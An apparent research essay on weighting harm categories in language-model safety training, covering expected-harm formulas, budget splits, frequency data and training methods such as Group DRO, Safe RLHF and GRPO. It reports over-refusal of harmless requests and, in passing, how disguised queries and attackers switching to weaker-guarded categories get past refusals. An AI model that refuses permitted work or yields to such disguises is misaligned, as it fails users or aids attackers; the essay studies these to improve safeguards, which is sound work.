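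Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A developer could make this mistake by counting the help that a refused biologist misses, but treating the refusal of a person in distress as harmless because it leaves them no worse off. The missed help counts in both cases, and it may matter a lot to the person in distress. *The Goldilocks Zone*, an article about suicide-related questions to chatbots, points to a shortage of mental health professionals and to evidence that some people disclose more when they aren't face to face with anyone.

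Elkan's rule also applies when a model can do more than answer or refuse. If one action is at least as good as another whatever the truth is, the other is never needed. Suppose a supportive reply that names a helpline and leaves out any method is better than a flat refusal for both a suicidal user and a user writing a novel. Then the model never has a reason to refuse flatly. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to direct people at risk towards human support.

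The hard part is estimating $P$. A threshold of 0.001 is useful only if the model can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Elkan notes that some classifiers give poor probabilities but still rank cases in the right order, and suggests finding the best cutoff by testing. A developer could do this, but harmful requests are so rare that it would have to label many thousands of requests to find enough harmful ones.

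### A weight for each category

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) explains that, in this theory, doubling the share of cases that call for a refusal has the same effect on the best decision as doubling the cost of missing one. A category's weight should therefore be its frequency multiplied by that cost. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly describes risk as the harm of an output multiplied by a chain of probabilities, namely that someone seeks harm, has a particular conversation and gets that output.

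That product leaves out what would have happened without the model. Someone who wants a scam email can often copy one from elsewhere. A fuller weight for category $c$ is

$$w_c = f_c\, s_c\, u_c$$

where $f_c$ is the frequency of harmful requests, $s_c$ is the severity when the model answers and the user acts on the answer, and $u_c$ is the share of that harm that wouldn't have happened without the model's help. If the model fails on a share $e_c$ of the requests, the total expected harm is $\sum_c w_c e_c$.

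The extra help, $u_c$, changes with the model and the user. It is close to zero when an expert asks for something in a textbook, and it rises when a new model can guide a novice through work that used to require training. It can include encouragement as well as information. A suicidal person may be able to find a method in a search engine, but a chatbot can also encourage the plan, which a search engine doesn't do.

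Attack success rates ignore severity and extra help, so they can rank categories misleadingly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave four large Chinese models 8,877 disguised versions of risky queries in Chinese. They recorded how often an answer broke the safety policy, and how often it broke the policy and also had medium or high practical value to the user. Four of their seven categories were:

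| Harm category | Unsafe answers | Actionable violations | Actionable share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 18.27% | 13.28% | 73% |
| Risks to minors | 18.58% | 12.12% | 65% |
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.03% | 11.68% | 51% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.87% | 7.71% | 37% |

Illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of the seven categories but the highest rate of actionable violations. Some of the unsafe answers would hurt hardly anyone, such as a faithful translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures.

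Actionability is closer to extra help than to severity. A usable tip on tax evasion does less damage than a usable tip on planting a bomb. If requests about violence and illegal activities were equally common, violence would have the higher expected harm once an actionable answer about it did 1.7 times as much damage as one about illegal activities. Yang and colleagues haven't released the internal scheme behind the actionability ratings, so other researchers can't check whether the raters applied it equally strictly to each category.

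### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $N$ safety examples to divide among several categories. Suppose also that the failure rate in each category follows the own-data term of the error law, $e_c = a\,n_c^{-p}$, with the same $a$ and $p$ everywhere. The best split minimises

$$\sum_c w_c\, a\, n_c^{-p} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_c n_c = N$$

One more example in category $c$ prevents about $p\,a\,w_c\,n_c^{-(1+p)}$ units of harm. If this number were higher in one category than in another, moving an example to the first would reduce the total. At the best split it must be the same everywhere, which gives

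$$n_c \propto w_c^{1/(1+p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the exponent is 2/3, so a category with 8 times the weight gets only 4 times as many examples. Each added example in a category helps less than the one before, so beyond a certain point the next example does more good in another category.

In a hypothetical case, a model receives 1,000 harmful requests about fraud each month, 100 about self-harm and 1 about biological weapons. The severities, which already account for the extra help, are 1, 80 and 27,000. Multiplying frequency by severity gives weights of 1,000, 8,000 and 27,000. Raised to the power 2/3, these become 100, 400 and 900, so a budget of 14,000 examples splits into 1,000, 4,000 and 9,000. The table compares this split with two simpler ones, using the coefficient $a = 2$ from the earlier examples.

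| Split | Fraud | Self-harm | Biological weapons | Harmful answers a month | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency and severity | 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 66 | 890 |
| Frequency alone | 11,425 | 2,461 | 114 | 23 | 5,400 |
| Equal shares | 4,667 | 4,667 | 4,667 | 32 | 1,050 |

Weighting by frequency alone produces about a third as many harmful answers as the best split but six times as much expected harm, because the model fails to refuse 19 per cent of the biology requests instead of 2 per cent. A developer who tracked only the number of harmful answers in real traffic would choose the worst of the three splits.

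Giving every category an equal share leads to only about 19 per cent more expected harm than the best split, so equal shares are a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know the right weights.

The exponent affects the best split less than one might expect. Guan and colleagues measured a refusal curve with an average exponent of about 0.28, which would change the best split to about 730, 3,700 and 9,570. Slower learning favours the heavily weighted categories because their returns diminish less quickly.

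The calculation leaves out the harm done by wrong refusals. If training on 9,000 biology refusals made the model refuse biologists' legitimate questions, the developer would have to weigh that harm against the gain, or use part of the budget for harmless biology questions.

### How transfer and uncertain severity change the split

Transfer between categories can change the best split a great deal. Suppose each example also counts as a tenth of an example in every other category. The best split then gives fraud no examples, self-harm about 3,710 and biology about 10,290. Fraud's failure rate still falls from 6.3 to 5.3 per cent, because the 14,000 examples in the other two categories count as 1,400 fraud examples, compared with the 1,000 it had without transfer.

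The pointing experiments of Shayegani and colleagues showed that real transfer is less uniform. A developer who relied on transfer to make a model refuse fraud requests would have to test whether it did, including when the requests were disguised. If transfer is stronger, so that the own-data coefficient is small in every category, the best split stays the same but a bad split does less damage.

Severity is harder to measure than transfer, and published scales represent large differences poorly. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test for models that accept images, has GPT-4o rate requests from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harm scores 1 to 3, irreversible but non-lethal harm 4 to 6, and lethal or catastrophic harm 7 to 10. A single death and a pandemic can therefore differ by at most 3 points. *HALF* (2025), which evaluates fairness rather than refusals, weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use 3:2:1.

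Such scales can rank harms sensibly and still be useless as weights if their range is too narrow. If fraud, self-harm and biological weapons had severities of 1, 2 and 3 in the example, biology would get 214 of the 14,000 examples, only 100 more than it gets from frequency alone.

A developer who doesn't know the true severity should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probability, because expected harm is proportional to severity. When the plausible values span orders of magnitude, the highest one mostly determines the average. If the severity of biological misuse is equally likely to be 2,700, 27,000 or 270,000, the average is 99,900, and biology's share of the examples rises from 64 to 81 per cent. Admitting uncertainty about a catastrophe can therefore increase its weight. Critics may reasonably find this suspicious, because anyone can take a larger share of the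 budget by adding an even worse scenario.

Errors in severity increase harm less than this sensitivity suggests. If the developer uses a severity of 27,000 and the true value is ten times lower, the resulting split causes about 21 per cent more expected harm than the best split. If the true value is ten times higher, it causes about 11 per cent more. These increases are small because the split still gives every category a substantial number of examples. A thousandfold error would be more serious.

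### How common harmful requests are

Frequency should be easier to estimate than severity because companies can count requests. But few figures are public, and few of those measure the quantity used in the formula.

The most detailed figures concern mental health. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages.

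These figures count people at risk. Many of them want support and never ask for anything that a model should withhold, so the number of harmful requests is probably lower. But a careless reply can hurt someone who only wanted to talk, so for self-harm, $f_c$ should count the conversations in which a bad answer could do damage, whether or not the user asks for a method.

OpenAI warns that the estimates are sensitive to small differences in measurement because the conversations are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If 0.05 per cent of messages have such signs, only about 5 per cent of the flagged messages actually have them. Under Elkan's rule, a 5 per cent chance is too low to justify an intervention that heavily burdens users who don't need it, but easily high enough for one that barely affects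 them. Anthropic uses such a classifier on claude.ai to show a banner with helplines, which is a minor inconvenience to a user who doesn't need it.

The definition of a category can affect its measured frequency even more than detection does. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Counting only real people who explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, 0.21 per cent of the conversations were about mental health. Counting every conversation that touched on the subject gave 4.90 per cent, 23 times as many. With $p = 0.5$, a 23-fold change in frequency would change the number of mental health examples, relative to other categories, by a factor of about 8.

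The higher figure is also uncertain. In a check against human reviewers, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the conversations that weren't about mental health. At that rate, it would flag nearly 5 per cent of a collection that had no mental health conversations. The people whose conversations are in a public collection may not resemble ChatGPT's users in general either.

The child safety figures from OpenAI and Anthropic count reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079 for the same months. Matching files against a list of known abuse images produced 84 per cent of Anthropic's reports, so its total mostly measures what people upload rather than how often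 they ask a model for something harmful.

Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months. That total isn't split by type of harm, and it includes bans for using Claude in unsupported regions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes individual scams, such as a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, but case studies can't show how common romance scams are.

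Test sets can't show how often each harm comes up in real use, because their makers choose how many prompts to write for it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) states that its collection covers harm categories and severity levels but doesn't estimate how common they are in real use. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even rough weights for most categories, although AI companies could do so from their own traffic.

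### Attackers who switch and users who don't

A count of past requests is a good guide only if people keep asking for the same things, and some attackers switch to whichever category the model refuses less reliably. Imagine 100 people who want to poison a crowd, half of whom ask about a biological agent and half about a chemical one. The model fails on 1 per cent of the biological requests and 20 per cent of the chemical ones, so if each person asks once, 10 or 11 get help. If they all learn that the chemical safeguards are weaker and switch, 20 get help. Further training on biology then doesn't reduce that number until the chemical safeguards improve.

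This matters for systems like Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose biology safeguards were far harder to break than their chemical ones in July 2026. But substitution has limits. A chemical weapon can't start an epidemic, so protecting biology still prevents the worst outcome even if every attacker turns to chemistry. A fraudster who can't get a phishing email also wouldn't ask for a nerve agent instead. It makes sense to group categories by the goals they serve and judge each group by the category with the weakest safeguards.

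Past frequencies can also mislead because they partly reflect past safeguards. If few people ask about pathogens because they expect a refusal or a ban, requests might increase if a developer relaxes the safeguards in response to the low count.

People in crisis behave differently because their distress determines what they ask about. Someone with suicidal thoughts may leave for another chatbot, but protecting the suicide category doesn't push the harm into other categories. Past frequency is therefore a much better guide for these users.

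They can still encounter a failure without looking for one. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article about chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If each of 200 messages had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 18 per cent. A test for this group should therefore use long, sincere conversations, while a test for attackers should allow many attempts and switches between categories.

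The same reply can also be riskier for one person than for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of personal advice, rates the likelihood of harm to the individual user separately from its severity. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood rating if the user has no income. A weight averaged over everyone who sends a similar message can be too low for users in crisis.

### Competing principles for setting weights

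Minimising expected harm is one principle among several. It is appealing because it counts every victim, uses whatever evidence exists on frequency and severity, and gives a definite answer. Critics can object that its answer for rare catastrophes rests on numbers that nobody has measured. A defender can reply that a developer who refuses to estimate those numbers still has to divide the budget, that any division implies some weights, and that writing the weights down at least lets other people dispute them.

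Someone who distrusts the probabilities may prefer to guard against the worst case by minimising the greatest expected harm from any single request. In the example, this would mean giving all 14,000 training examples to biological weapons. Even then, the expected harm of a biology request would be about 456, while that of a self-harm request would be at most 80, even if the model always answered it. With no transfer between categories, the model might answer every fraud and self-harm request, and the total expected harm would be more than ten times as high as with the best split.

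Few people would accept that result, but a moderate version is easier to defend. A developer can set a maximum failure rate for catastrophic categories, devote as much training as needed to meet it, and allocate the rest according to expected harm. Choosing the maximum is then the hard part, because each further reduction towards zero takes more training.

Minimising expected harm and guarding against the worst case can conflict within a single scale. Yuan and colleagues graded the failures of OpenAI's models on four levels that combine severity with the likelihood of real harm. In their summary, an answer is "negligible" if harm is extremely unlikely and "high" if the worst-case severity is high. An answer with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe fits both descriptions. A grader minimising expected harm would want to know how tiny the chance is, but one guarding against the worst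 case would choose "high" regardless.

One argument for equal protection is that a fraud victim can fairly ask why their safety should depend on how many others are at risk of something worse. Guaranteeing every category a minimum share of the budget would partly answer this complaint. In the example, a minimum of one fifth would cut fraud's failure rate from 6.3 to 3.8 per cent and raise total expected harm by only about 4 per cent. A minimum also limits the harm done if the weights are wrong.

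If each category gets a minimum number of examples, the result depends on how someone draws the categories. Splitting "illegal activities" into fraud, theft, smuggling and counterfeiting would give it four minimums instead of one. A maximum failure rate is harder to manipulate, because splitting a category doesn't change how often the model fails on each request. But even if every category has the same maximum, a 5 per cent failure rate affects far more people in a common category than in a rare one.

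Irreversible harm has a claim to priority because nobody can compensate a person who has died, whereas a bank can refund a fraud victim and a company can learn from mistakes that people survive. If the developer multiplied the weights for self-harm and biological weapons by 10, the split would be about 230 for fraud, 4,240 for self-harm and 9,530 for biological weapons, and fraud's failure rate would double to about 13 per cent.

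One objection is that harm that could be reversed often isn't. Many fraud victims never get their money back, and some harms that look financial end in ruined health. Another objection is that the severity scores may already reflect permanence, in which case the extra factor counts it twice. The principle also doesn't provide a way to compare one death with a million. However, it does support giving weight to self-harm, which is overlooked in the usual focus on mass casualties, because a suicide is as irreversible as any other death.

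These principles differ less in practice than in theory. All except the pure worst-case rule would give every category in the example at least some protection, and all of them would rule out a split by frequency alone if it left the model failing on a fifth of biology requests.

### Whether present practice follows severity or frequency

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, and in practice developers give one more weight than the other.

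The safeguards around the model depend mainly on severity. The capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards don't account for how many users try to cause harm. OpenAI also adapted the safeguards on GPT-5.6 to each model's capability profile. Capability is closest to the extra-help factor $u_c$ in the formula, so these policies cover severity and extra help but not frequency, the third factor.

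At the best split, failure rates are proportional to $w_c^{-p/(1+p)}$, which is $w_c^{-1/3}$ when $p = 0.5$. In the example, biology has 27 times the weight of fraud, and its failure rate is a third as high. A sensible developer should therefore aim for some unevenness. But if the thirty-fold gap in AISI's attack times reflected a thirty-fold gap in failure rates, this rough calculation implies that biology would need $30^3 = 27{,}000$ times the weight of the other harms to justify it.

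That weighting is conceivable when biology is compared with scams. If harmful biology requests were a thousand times rarer than scam requests, each would have to be 27 million times as harmful, but a pandemic could kill millions of people, while a typical scam costs one person some money. The weighting is much harder to justify when biology is compared with chemical weapons or suicide. The calculation also assumes that each training example adds the same protection in every category. If models are easier to protect against biology requests, a large gap between categories could make sense with much smaller weights.

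Frequency has more influence on everyday harms. OpenAI said it began its work on severe mental health symptoms with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. These reasons match the two main factors in the formula, frequency and severity. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, and OpenAI estimated that undesired responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent across the areas it covered. Public test sets also lean towards harms that people perceive as common, as Xie and colleagues suspected.

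A model's refusals sometimes track neither severity nor frequency. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone, using 144 basic tasks such as harassment, fake reviews and scams. The agents refused openly malicious tasks, such as sending someone a threat, far more often than covert ones such as fraud, even though fraud can do severe damage. The harm was clear from the wording of the openly malicious tasks but not from that of the covert ones. Giving fraud more weight in training wouldn't fix this unless the training examples included tasks with the same innocent wording.

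Lawsuits now put pressure on OpenAI to give everyday harms more weight. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they knowingly marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, the authorities or friends.

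These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Even if a court accepted all the allegations, individual cases wouldn't show how often the model fails. Several of the complaints aren't about refusals either. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) relays the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Training on more examples of self-harm refusals would do little to change that.

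Legal pressure is biased toward harms that have already happened, such as a death, because a court can't award damages for a pandemic that might happen. But besides damages, the states want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values.

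## Ways to put category weights into training, and what they cost

Most ways of putting category weights into training change either the examples a model learns from or the penalty for getting them wrong. Researchers have tested few of these methods on separate harm categories. Much of the evidence comes from translation, photographs and mathematics, where it is easier to see how a method works and what its drawbacks are.

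### More examples, or the same ones more often

The simplest way to strengthen a category is to write more examples for it. In the pointing experiments of Shayegani and colleagues, leaving a category out of training roughly tripled its failures, so new examples can help a lot when a category has almost none. Examples are expensive when only specialists can write them. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) stress the value of also adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, which they call contrast examples.

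A developer without new examples can show the model the existing ones more often. The usual formula, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, apply to languages, draws from category $c$ with probability

$$p_c = \frac{n_c^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{1/\tau}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples and $\tau$ is the "temperature". At $\tau = 1$, large categories dominate, and higher values bring the shares closer together. With 10,000 examples for fraud and 100 for biological weapons, 10,100 draws would work out as follows:

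| Temperature | Biology's share of draws | Views of each biology example | Views of each fraud example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 28% | 28.8 | 0.72 |
| Very high | 50% | 50.5 | 0.51 |

The formula depends only on the size of each category, so a developer who has chosen weights by severity and frequency would set the shares directly.

The main alternative to temperature sampling is to multiply each example's loss by a weight for its category. To match a temperature of 5, each biology example would need a weight of 28.8 and each fraud example 0.72. Li and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset, but real training uses small batches. With 32 examples per batch and no extra sampling, about 73 per cent of batches would contain no biology, and in the rest one or two biology examples would cause a sudden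 large update. Sampling at a temperature of 5 would put about nine biology examples in an average batch.

Li and colleagues compared sampling with loss weights on translation from English into Czech (56 million sentence pairs) and Romanian (600,000). The size of the updates varied much less with sampling (0.62, against 2.25 with loss weights), and the model learned faster. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss on new text.

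Faster learning made overfitting more likely. In a run with French and Romanian, high temperatures made the model overfit the Romanian examples before it had finished learning French. Li and colleagues therefore started at a temperature of 5 and switched to 1 halfway through. Compared with a temperature of 1 throughout, this raised BLEU, a translation score, by 3.1 points for the smallest languages and lowered it by 0.2 for the largest. Staying at 5 helped the smallest languages about as much but lowered the score for the largest by another 1.5 points.

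A harm category with 100 examples would probably overfit much sooner than Romanian did. Repeating examples also doesn't increase the effective number of examples. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports severe overfitting in safety training with DPO and attributes it to models learning the preferred and rejected answers in a pair unequally well. Changing the weights of whole categories wouldn't correct that imbalance.

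### Why loss weights can fade

The effect of a loss weight can disappear if training goes on long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They made errors on one animal count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation remained. Networks with different weights agreed on 82 per cent of labels, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 per cent).

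The reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. It then lowers the loss further by making all its scores more extreme. Let $s$ be the scale of the scores, $\gamma_h$ the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest harmful biology requests, and $\gamma_b$ the distance to the nearest harmless ones. Under the usual loss, an example at distance $\gamma$ contributes about $e^{-s\gamma}$. If harmful requests have weight $\lambda$, the boundary settles where both sides push equally hard:

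$$\lambda e^{-s\gamma_h} = e^{-s\gamma_b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma_h - \gamma_b = \frac{\ln\lambda}{s}$$

A weight of 256 moves the boundary noticeably when $s$ is 10, because the two distances then differ by 0.55. When $s$ reaches 1,000, they differ by only 0.006. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect.

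This calculation also explains which remedies work. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which keeps $s$ from growing, and it restored some of the weights' influence in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Early stopping ends training while $s$ is still small. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit $s$ and restored none of the weights' influence. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls more slowly. If the loss is proportional to $(s\gamma)^{-\alpha}$, the scale cancels out and the ratio of the distances stays at $\lambda^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ however long training lasts.

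Changing the examples had a more lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the networks' predictions shifted towards the other class, and loss weights did not shift them back. By the same reasoning, adding a new biology example close to the decision boundary can move the boundary permanently, while giving extra weight to an existing one may not.

People usually stop training language models well before the effect of loss weights would fade. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but people normally fine-tune it for three or four. Guan and colleagues made only two passes through their refusal data. Loss weights should therefore have some effect in ordinary safety training, though a large model may fit a small set of refusals quickly,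 which would make the effect fade sooner. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

A chat model also writes word by word and can phrase a refusal in many ways, so its loss may never get as close to zero as a cat-and-dog classifier's. A developer can check this by recording the training loss for each category after every pass. If the loss is almost zero for biology but the model still fails on new biology requests, giving the old examples more weight is unlikely to help. Too much weight can also do damage. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that badly set weights can make training unstable or favour narrow signals over general performance.

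### Weights that follow the worst category

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the weights during training so that the category with the highest loss gets the most attention. Its aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_c L_c(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_c$ is the average loss in category $c$. The algorithm gives each category a share $q_c$ of the attention. In simplified form, each step multiplies $q_c$ by $e^{\eta L_c}$, rescales the shares to add up to 1, and then updates the model with each category's loss weighted by its share. Suppose fraud has a loss of 0.2, biology has a loss of 1.2, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. Starting from equal shares, biology would get 62 per cent after one step and 92 per cent after five if the losses stayed the same. As biology's loss falls towards that of fraud, the shares stop moving.

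Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on bird photographs, faces and pairs of sentences. Each dataset had a rare group that broke a common pattern. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird pictures, for example, showed a waterbird on land. Accuracy on the worst group was:

| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
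|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the sentence pairs, equal sampling made results slightly worse even for the worst-performing group, apparently because the model fit the rare group better and the others less well.

These gains depended on early stopping or strong regularisation. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the face model until it fitted its training data, Group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group. The training loss was almost zero in every group, so Group DRO had no high-loss group to weight more heavily.

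They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_c}$ to each group's loss, because models overfit small groups more. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered the average from 96.6 to 93.7. Setting $C$ too high improved performance on the small groups but worsened it on the large ones.

Plain Group DRO treats a given loss in fraud as just as bad as the same loss in biology. Multiplying each category's loss $L_c$ by a weight would correct that. Ambiguity is harder to correct. If people disagree about which requests in a category are harmful, its loss will stay high whatever the model learns, and Group DRO will keep giving that category more training.

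*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related problem in an experiment on mathematics. A simple version of the method raised success on the worst group of problems from 33.9 to 37.7 per cent, but concentrated training on about 12 groups. A version with steadier estimates spread training over about 24 groups and reached 39.6 per cent.

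### A limit for each kind of harm

A developer may find it easier to state an acceptable failure rate than a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a limit into reinforcement learning by training two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The language model then tries to maximise average helpfulness $J_R$ while keeping average harm $J_C$, measured relative to the limit, at or below zero:

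$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on harm. Training raises $\lambda$ while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it while the model is within the limit.

Annotators checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, but the harm model combines them into one score, so good results in one category can offset failures in another. If 90 per cent of prompts have a harm score of −1 and the other 10 per cent, all about biology, score +5, the average is −0.4. The model therefore meets the limit on average harm while failing on every biology prompt.

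The general theory behind Safe RLHF allows any number of limits. A developer could set a maximum failure rate $b_c$ for each category and update a separate multiplier:

$$\lambda_c \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_c + \eta\,(J_c - b_c)\right)$$

Here $J_c$ is the category's measured failure rate. Suppose the limits are 5 per cent for fraud and 0.1 per cent for biology. If the model fails on 4 per cent of fraud requests and 2 per cent of biology requests, the multiplier for fraud shrinks and the one for biology grows. The multipliers act as category weights that training sets automatically. But they depend on how hard each limit is to meet, so the developer has to set the limits according to how severe it judges each category to be.

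Very low limits are also hard to enforce. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of biology requests has about a 37 per cent chance of showing no failures in 1,000 answers, so changes in the multiplier would depend largely on chance. If no model can meet all the limits at once, some multipliers will keep growing.

Later versions of Safe RLHF still use a single limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a statistical guarantee that the model stays within that limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers to those of existing methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also changed the harm model, so the penalty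 may not explain all of the improvement.

The criticism of Safe RLHF's original harm model matters for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. The harm model rated this answer unsafe, with a score of 0.80. Using such a model to enforce a strict limit on burglary would teach the language model to avoid harmless conversations about locks.

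### Severity in the reward

Reinforcement learning can also penalise some harmful answers more than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use the reward $r - C s$, where $r$ is helpfulness, $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and $C$ is the penalty. To grade by severity, a developer could give each category its own $C$. The size of $C$ needs care, because the ideal model under this objective chooses answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

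$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r - C s}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new model close to it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 1 makes an unsafe answer about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise equal safe one. A penalty of 2 makes it about 485 million times less likely. Severities that differ by a factor of thousands therefore can't serve directly as values of $C$.

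Very large penalties also make training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues avoid such penalties by changing the preference pairs. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. In a weak category, where the model's own answers are mostly harmful, dropping these pairs could remove much of the data the developer needs.

A severity weight can also cancel out without anyone noticing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and turns their rewards into advantages:

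$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Multiplying every reward for biology prompts by 8 also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by 8, so the advantages don't change. The developer would have to apply the weight after this step or sample biology prompts more often.

Even that may do little for a very weak category. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that when every answer in a GRPO group is unsafe, the model learns nothing about safety from that group. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being safe, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight will contain a safe answer. They therefore also train the model directly on safe reference answers.

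The Beacon method rewards an answer to a harmful prompt by its safety score alone. For a benign prompt, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. In a made-up example, a needless refusal that scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty would get a reward of 0.6 instead of 1.0. Beacon also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but only on benign prompts.

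Over-refusal on XSTest was 1.20 per cent with these two measures and 14.40 per cent without them. The effect on harmful answers is less clear, because the average safety errors don't seem to combine the same tests in every row. The only categories in Chen and colleagues' "category-aware" rewards are harmful and benign, so the results don't show whether biology and fraud can have different weights. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It gives higher rewards on harmful prompts when the model recognises the danger early in its reasoning, and uses a separate reward model to discourage refusals of benign ones.

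Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, come closer to grading by severity. Their reward model takes a written policy as input along with the conversation. To teach it severity, they had a language model split each harm category into narrower violations, rank these by severity, and write a series of guidelines, the most lenient banning only the worst few violations and each stricter one banning more. They kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be 95 per cent confident that over 95 per cent of conversations that violated the more lenient one also violated the stricter one. Establishing this takes at least 59 such conversations, even if there are no exceptions. The reward model then learned to give the same answer a higher safety score under the more lenient guideline.

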